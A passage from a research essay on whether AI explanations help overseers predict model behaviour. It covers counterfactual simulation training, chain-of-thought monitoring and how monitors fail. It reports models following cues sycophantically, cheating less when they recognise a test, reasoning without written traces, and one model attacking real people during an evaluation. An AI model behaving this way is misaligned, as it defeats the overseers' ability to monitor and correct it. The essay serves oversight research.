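Here $r^+$ is reasoning that led the student to the right prediction, $r^-$ is reasoning that failed to do so, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the corresponding answers. The first term makes the successful text more probable, and the second makes the failed text less probable. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The weight $R$ is 5 when the reasoning changed the student's prediction, for better or worse. To keep the teacher's answers stable, Hase and Potts also train the teacher on its own responses to some of the counterfactual questions.

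With cues, the student acts as a monitor that looks for answers the cue has changed. Its recall is the share of those answers that it identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly expects to change. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two rates into a balanced score,

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})},$$

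which is zero for a monitor that always predicts a change or never does. It rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. (The SNLI rates imply an even larger rise, of more than 55 points, so they may come from a different run or average.) A student that saw only the teacher's answers did about as well after training as before. The improvement therefore came from the reasoning text.

They also trained models on general counterfactuals, which are related questions written by a language model, for example by changing "most" to "least". They kept only questions on which the teacher and student disagreed. Here the student's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but it fell slightly on MMLU.

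*Would this change your answer?* cites the gap between 35 points and 2 as evidence that results with cues may overstate general performance. The first figure is in G-mean and the second in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable. But if a cue changed one answer in five, raising recall from 12% to 87% would add 15 points of accuracy, so the gap would still be large with both figures in accuracy.

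### When the teacher becomes easier to predict

There were eight comparisons, covering four datasets with two kinds of counterfactual each. In two of them, which used general counterfactuals on everyday moral judgments and legal questions, the student became more accurate, but so did a student that never saw the teacher's explanations. The teacher's answers had become more predictable, and its explanations helped the student no more than before.

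The reward depends only on whether the student's prediction is correct, so a model can raise it by making its decisions easier to predict. A lender that refused everyone would be perfectly predictable, whatever reasons it gave. Less drastically, a lender that claims to decide by income but uses postcodes might start using income. Its explanation would then be true of its new policy. An applicant might welcome the change, but the explanation still would not tell her why the lender refused her last year.

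The gain from explanations is the student's accuracy with them minus its accuracy without them, so accuracy with explanations can rise while the gain stays the same. Suppose the student scores 70% without explanations and 75% with them before training, then 75% and 80% afterwards. Accuracy with explanations has risen by 5 points, but the gain is still 5 points. The NSG would still rise slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20, because the same gain is a larger share of the errors the student makes without explanations.

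When prompts contain cues, training can make the teacher follow them more often. The teacher's reasoning can correct the student's prediction only if the student would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when the cue has changed the teacher's answer. Giving these cases extra weight rewards the teacher for following the cue as well as for disclosing its influence. Hase and Potts report that a weight above 5 can increase cue-following, and they chose 5 because it kept the rate roughly constant in large models. Training guided only by the monitor's score could therefore produce a model that is more sycophantic but reliably discloses this.

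In the other two comparisons with general counterfactuals, the reasoning did become more useful. Its contribution to the student's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about whether an excuse is reasonable. One of the excuse questions shows how reasoning can help predict the counterfactual answer more than it explains the original one. A parent has stopped taking a son camping because the boy knows how to swim, and in the counterfactual because he cannot swim. The teacher rejected both excuses. After training, its reasoning about the first excuse included the remark that children who can't swim can still go camping. This helped the student predict the second answer, but it is hardly a reason for rejecting the first excuse, since the boy in that question can swim. The instructions for rewriting explicitly allow facts that bear on the counterfactual,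 provided the text does not refer to it.

### True reports or learned phrases

After training, gpt-oss-120b writes sentences such as "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." These sentences may accurately report what its answer depended on, or the model may have learned to write them because they score well on the test.

The low rate of false positives favors the first reading. A phrase that the model attached to every answer would produce many false alarms, as happened in one earlier study. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behavior, using reports from a stronger model's experiments as examples. After training, the model attributed its moral verdicts to the user's stated opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict, up from 1%. But it also did so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had not changed the verdict,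 so these attributions gave almost no information about whether the opinion had mattered.

Results on new material are mixed. The table gives the monitor's G-mean, in percent, before and after Counterfactual Simulation Training on MMLU questions.

| Test | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MMLU questions | gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 79 |
| School science questions | gpt-oss-20b | 55 | 90 |
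| Moral judgments | gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 64 |
| Medical exam questions | gpt-oss-20b | 25 | 72 |
| Cues absent from training | Qwen3-235B | 35 | 70 |
| Persuading cues | Qwen3-235B | 34 | 72 |
| Dissuading cues (separate training run) | Qwen3-235B | 53 | 57 |

The new cues included a user's memory of a school lesson and an answer from a ouija board. The model had not been trained on examples of admitting to these cues, so it had learned something broader than a few fixed sentences. But each cue still pointed to one option, so a template such as "because this source favors B, I will answer B" fits them all.

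The model would still have to use the template at the right times, but this may not require self-knowledge. Hase and Potts pointed 80% of their cues at wrong options, and the models usually know the right one. If a model is about to give an answer that looks wrong and a cue recommends it, the cue is probably responsible. An outsider can draw the same inference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts of Qwen3-8B answering exam questions with cues. It identified 75% of the answers that depended on the cue, with 10% false positives.

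The results for dissuading cues are harder to reconcile with a general ability to report influence. When a question has two options, a professor who rules out A in effect recommends B. These cues changed Qwen's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as the persuading ones (22%), so the model was using them. Hase and Potts trained it on admissions about these cues, and it learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. They suspect that language models handle negation badly. That could explain the result, but it would also mean that the model can be influenced by a remark without being able to report it.

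Training on cues also did not improve performance on general counterfactuals, or vice versa. If the model had gained a better general understanding of what its answers depend on, performance should have improved on both.

The clearest case of explanations being shaped by the student's test comes from an experiment in which Hase and Potts moved the cue to the counterfactual question. The teacher was given a plain question, and the student had to predict the teacher's answer after a cue was added. The teacher began to write about how it would respond to a cue, but it had to guess which of the six to discuss. It might describe its response to a comment marking the correct answer when the counterfactual question quoted a professor instead. Even if such statements are true, they do not explain the teacher's answer to the plain question.

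There is also evidence that training can tie a model's reports to its behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The training labels came from the model's behavior before training, but training changed that behavior somewhat, so some labels no longer described it. If the model had only learned to reproduce the labels, its reports should have matched the old behavior. When the old and new behavior called for different reports, its reports matched the new behavior 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on whether it would refuse a request.

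Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt to another. Patching shifted the model's answer and its report in largely the same places, with a correlation of 0.89. In a comparison model whose reports did not follow its new behavior, the correlation was 0.53. This suggests that the answer and the report came to share part of their computation.

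The effect appeared only when an extra term in the loss kept the model's behavior close to the original. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels, accurate reports required about 70% of the labels to match the model's current behavior, and at 60% the reports became inaccurate. Counterfactual Simulation Training plausibly meets similar conditions, since it collects fresh answers each round and trains the teacher on some of its own responses. But Guo and colleagues asked their models directly about a named cue, while a model that explains its answer without such a question must also identify the cue as worth mentioning.

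More varied training may carry over better. *Would this change your answer?* also trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit to a prompt would change its behavior. The training examples were unusual behaviors, mostly from real conversations, and none targeted the cue tests. Before training, the model answered yes to nearly every question about removing a user's opinion. Afterwards, it correctly answered yes for 82% of the verdicts that depended on the opinion, with 9% false positives. It did less well on exam questions with cues, where it correctly answered yes for 83% of the answers that depended on the cue but had 53% false positives.

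Accurate reports of this kind may not come from introspection. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Both models could have learned general facts about how Qwen behaves.

An admission that a cue affected the answer can be true even if it is a learned phrase. On SNLI, the student could usually tell from the trained model's reasoning whether the answer would differ without the cue. These admissions are therefore mostly accurate about what the answer depends on, for the kind of cue used in training. They also describe steps in which the model works out one answer and then defers to somebody else. This account comes from the rewriting instructions, and nobody checked it against the computation that produced the original answer.

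Training may have made the explanation accurate. The reasoning comes before the answer, so a model that has learned to write out its own conclusion and then defer to the cue may now reach its answers that way. Researchers could check by deleting the sentence in which the model defers and letting it continue. If it then gave the answer it had argued for, the deferral would be part of how it decides, but if it still gave the cued answer, the cue would be influencing the answer through something other than that sentence.

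## Which oversight uses a simulation gain can support

An explanation that improves a student's predictions can help someone oversee a model, even if nobody knows whether it describes the model's computation. How much it helps depends on what the overseer wants to do. The table lists five uses.

| Use | Is accurate prediction enough? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting behavior on similar inputs | Yes | A gain on inputs like the expected ones |
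| Detecting reliance on a named factor | Yes, if the test isolates the factor | A gain on pairs that differ in that factor |
| Finding a factor nobody thought to vary | No | A wider search, or inspection of the model's internals |
| Extrapolating to new conditions | Only if the account stays true there | Tests in the new conditions, or knowledge of the mechanism |
| Repairing the model | No | A trial repair that has the expected effect |

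A hospital that wants to forecast how a diagnostic model will treat next month's patients needs only accurate predictions, so a gain on similar patients is direct evidence that the explanations help. It doesn't matter who wrote the explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, borrowed explanations kept about nine tenths of the gain, so a forecaster would lose little by using them. The hospital should also look at accuracy, because students in that study still got roughly a fifth of their predictions wrong with explanations. If the hospital can run the model on sample patients, it may not need a student.

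A regulator who suspects a lender of using postcodes doesn't need to know the mechanism. Changing only the postcode and rerunning the software would mostly settle whether the lender uses them. Zaman and Srivastava similarly argue that once people can name a factor, existing methods can intervene on it and measure its influence on a language model, even if the chain of thought never mentions it. Explanations matter more when rerunning is impractical, for instance when a monitor watches an agent at work. A simulation test can then measure whether the explanations disclose the factor, provided that its question pairs isolate that factor. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that vary one concept at a time, because these miss how factors combine. That is a good reason to use varied pairs for forecasting, but a pair that differs in both income and postcode can't show which mattered.

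A simulation gain does little to help an overseer find a factor that nobody thought to vary. An explanation may mention something unexpected, which the overseer can then test. But if an explanation omits a factor that stays constant throughout the test, students lose no points, so a high score doesn't show that the explanations are complete. The students' errors are more useful here than the gain. Errors on one driving dilemma suggested that gender had influenced GPT-5.2, but they could reveal this only because the dilemmas happened to vary gender.

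Extrapolation is risky because accounts that fit the test cases equally well can give different predictions for new ones. The "income" and "postcode" accounts of the lender agree on 95% of its current applicants, but might agree on far fewer in a city where many rich people live in rejected postcodes. Knowing the mechanism helps an overseer predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs. A true account of the factors would also be enough, if it remained true in the new city. A gain measured only on current applicants is not evidence that it would remain true there.

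To repair a system, engineers need to know the real cause of a failure and often its location. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the chain of thought will look for the wrong fault. A student given either the real cause or the chain of thought would predict that the car drives on, so a simulation test on such cases would score the two explanations equally.

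Some repairs require knowing only which factor the lender uses. Engineers could stop the lender from using postcodes by removing them from its data. If they believed the lender's explanation and removed income instead, no decision would change, which would show them that the explanation was wrong.

### The case for monitoring unfaithful reasoning

Much oversight consists of watching for particular behaviors, such as cheating on a task, and a monitor can do this without a full account of the model's reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defends chains of thought on these grounds. It asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and it compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. If a model has to use the scratchpad to carry out a complicated plan, some trace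 of the plan should appear there, even if the text doesn't accurately report all of the model's reasoning.

METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had presumably used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

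By a strict standard, the text is faithful only if it acknowledges the clue. METR also used a relaxed standard, which a text can meet by showing every major step of the reasoning instead. In one of its invented examples, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The text misreports where the formula came from but shows the calculation, so it meets only the relaxed standard.

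The models often failed the strict standard, even with difficult clues. But among 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. The true number could be higher, because METR checked by hand only the runs that a language model had flagged.

METR then had another language model judge whether a solution relied on a clue. This detector was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. When the model solving the problem could understand the clue without writing anything, the detector still flagged 99% of the runs that used it.

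These figures are not a gain, because they don't show how well the detector would have done without the reasoning text. It might still have beaten chance, since a detector could learn something from a problem's difficulty alone. The runs with clues used problems that the model never solved unaided, while the runs without clues used problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts.

The false alarm rate also matters if the behavior is rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 other runs. Only one alarm in 39 would be correct. That may still be acceptable if the alarms are only used to select runs for closer inspection.

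*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). The property may be an outcome (whether the agent cheated), a process (whether it applied a certain theorem) or an influence (whether a hint affected its answer). A monitor can predict an outcome without knowing what mechanism produced it or what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Predicting influence is the closest of the three to counterfactual simulation, because it concerns what the agent would have done without the hint.

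To score reports of influence, let $p_1$ be the rate at which a model gives a certain answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the rate without it. If the hint raises the rate, the share of those answers that must have depended on it is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If $m$ is the share of those answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the influence, the sensitivity score is

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{R}\right).$$

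For example, if a hint raises an answer's rate from 20% to 50%, it accounts for at least 60% of those answers. If only 15% of the texts acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.25. The calculation assumes that when the hint is present, the model reaches the answer without its influence at a rate no higher than $p_0$. It doesn't show which answers the hint influenced, so it supports claims about a model's usual reporting but not about any one explanation.

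A model could get a perfect sensitivity score by always mentioning the hint, even when the hint didn't affect its answer. Guan and colleagues therefore also use a combined score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it as sensitivity multiplied by specificity, which is the share of negative cases that the monitor clears. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Bürger and colleagues report only sensitivity because their experiments usually can't establish that a hint had no influence on an answer.

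### Influences that the text leaves out

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to include every critical cause and to give sound reasons that affect the answer. Part of their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues that put hints to the answer in the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A monitor that relied on these acknowledgments would miss most of the hints' influence.

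Barez and colleagues also consider the view that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data but justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor could use to check the diagnosis. They reply that doctors may trust such explanations too much and overlook biases in how the model actually reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A simulation gain can't settle this dispute because it measures whether people can predict the model's answer, while the doctor wants to know whether that answer is right.

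METR argues that the hints in the hint experiments were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it need not mention the hint, but it will probably leave traces if it must work through a puzzle. Hint experiments are also becoming less informative because newer models follow hints less often, leaving fewer cases to score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on them.

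Bürger and colleagues show that the reply has limits. They chose tasks so hard that the models had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought, so the models could not simply have settled on an answer and then written a justification for it. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never mentioned either influence.

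They suggest that a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Or an attribute might slightly bias many steps without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues found unreported influences in both kinds of case. They expect monitoring to work better when the behavior itself requires long reasoning, as METR's harder clues probably did.

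The two sets of results are compatible because a chain of thought can be good evidence of a long plan but poor evidence of a small bias. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that hidden information can nudge a model's choices and may cause some harm but would not permit complex scheming. But for a lender or a hospital, a small bias may be the main concern. An overseer there should vary the suspected factor directly, because its absence from the chain of thought is weak evidence that it had no influence.

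### Average gains and rare failures

Explanations may fail in the cases that matter most even when an overseer has chosen the right kind of test and found a substantial gain. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG is an average-case metric and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an NSG of 28% in the study, but on 6.4% of test pairs (95% confidence interval about 5.7% to 7.1%), all five students were wrong after reading its explanation. The explanations did not cause all of these errors, but an overseer who relied on the students would be misinformed in every one of these cases.

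Consulting several students gives less protection than one might expect, because they tend to fail on the same cases. If each of five students were wrong on a fifth of pairs and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about 3 pairs in 10,000. The actual figure is about 200 times higher. Adding more students of the same kind would probably not catch many of these shared errors.

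The average can also hide failures that are much rarer and more serious. If 10 of the 10,000 cases involve a dangerous action, and the explanations turn a correct prediction into a wrong one in all ten, the gain falls by only 0.1 percentage points. That is too small to notice in a study with a margin of error of half a point. If the explanations also corrected a thousand harmless errors, the gain would still be large.

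Ruling out rare failures takes many test cases. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each independent case, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an overseer would need about 30,000 cases with no failures, and the result would apply only to cases drawn the same way. Deliberately looking for dangerous cases and reporting them separately is more efficient, but it requires some idea of where they might be.

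### Teachers with a reason to mislead

Mayne and colleagues tested their teachers in settings where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. They leave open how the results relate to settings where a model might try to hide its reasoning.

A lender illustrates the difficulty. It refuses most unsuccessful applicants because of their incomes and says so truthfully. It refuses a few because of their ethnicity and blames their incomes. A test that uses only the ordinary refusals would find the explanations accurate and helpful, just as it would for a lender that was honest about every refusal. In terms of the odds used earlier,

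$$\frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{always honest})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{honest only in ordinary cases})} = 1.$$

More tests of the same kind would not change the odds, so the overseer has to test cases in which the lender would have something to hide.

A language model may also behave differently if it recognizes the test. Mayne and colleagues saw signs of such recognition in their study but considered it rare. Newer models show it much more often. In one pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

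A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for evidence inside the model that it had considered this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the audits linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, and criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

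*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. Still, a student who had learned about Fable 5.2 only from runs labeled as tests would greatly underestimate how often it cheats in unlabeled runs.

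A model's stated judgments can also be a poor guide to its conduct. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. A student who expected the model to act on its stated judgment would often have been wrong, and other models showed similar results. This doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive anyone, but the mismatch is a problem for an overseer whether or not it did.

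METR's case for monitoring depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, and that need is shrinking. 凤凰网科技 reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models tested, the figure was about 6 minutes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

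Wang and colleagues expect the trend to continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. They found that better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write in one. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

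The institute still considers monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had recommended that developers use such monitoring alongside other safety methods, while warning that it might be fragile. But a simulation gain measured on an older model, which had to write out more of its reasoning, may not carry over to its successor.

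Researchers could measure part of the problem by training a model to follow a known rule, rewarding it for concealing the rule, and comparing its simulation gain with that of a model trained on the same rule without the reward. A much lower gain for the rewarded model would show that ordinary tests overstate how informative explanations are when a model has an incentive to conceal. A small difference would provide only limited reassurance, because a model trained to conceal one rule may not resemble a model that has acquired its own reasons for concealment.

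### What a report of a gain should state

A report should first give the students' accuracy with and without explanations, since the same NSG can come from very different accuracies. It should also describe what the students saw in the baseline and include the score of a student that always repeats the teacher's original answer. If a teacher keeps its answer on 70% of the pairs, that rule scores 70%, and an explanation can look informative just by persuading students to follow the rule. A second comparison might give students a few of the teacher's past answers in place of the explanation.

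Readers need to know who the students were and how each scored, because a hospital cannot tell from an average over five language models whether its doctors would benefit. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their students were not the most capable available, and that stronger ones might learn more from the explanations or need them less. Readers also need to know whether anyone trained the model to write explanations that raise these students' scores, because such training makes a gain weaker evidence of faithfulness.

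A report of a simulation gain should include where the counterfactuals came from, which features changed and how often the teacher's answer changed with them. Listing the features that never varied is just as useful, because the gain provides no evidence about those. The counterfactual pairs should be realistic if the gain will be used for forecasting, and should isolate a factor if it will be used to detect reliance on that factor. If the overseer is worried about concealment, some pairs should give the teacher a reason to conceal something, and the report should mention any signs that the teacher recognized the test.

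A cross-model control matters most in a report that a model has disclosed something about itself. The report should give the gain from the teacher's own explanations and the gain from another model's explanations, using the same students and questions for both. If the two gains are nearly equal, the teacher's explanations may still be useful for forecasting, but the gain is little evidence that the teacher has special access to its own decisions.

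Finally, the report should describe the worst cases by giving the lowest score on any dataset as well as the average, and by counting the predictions that explanations changed from right to wrong. Among the pairs that every student got wrong with the explanation, it should state how many they also got wrong without it. Someone should then read those cases individually, because a few wrong predictions about a dangerous action are more worrying than 640 about bank marketing.
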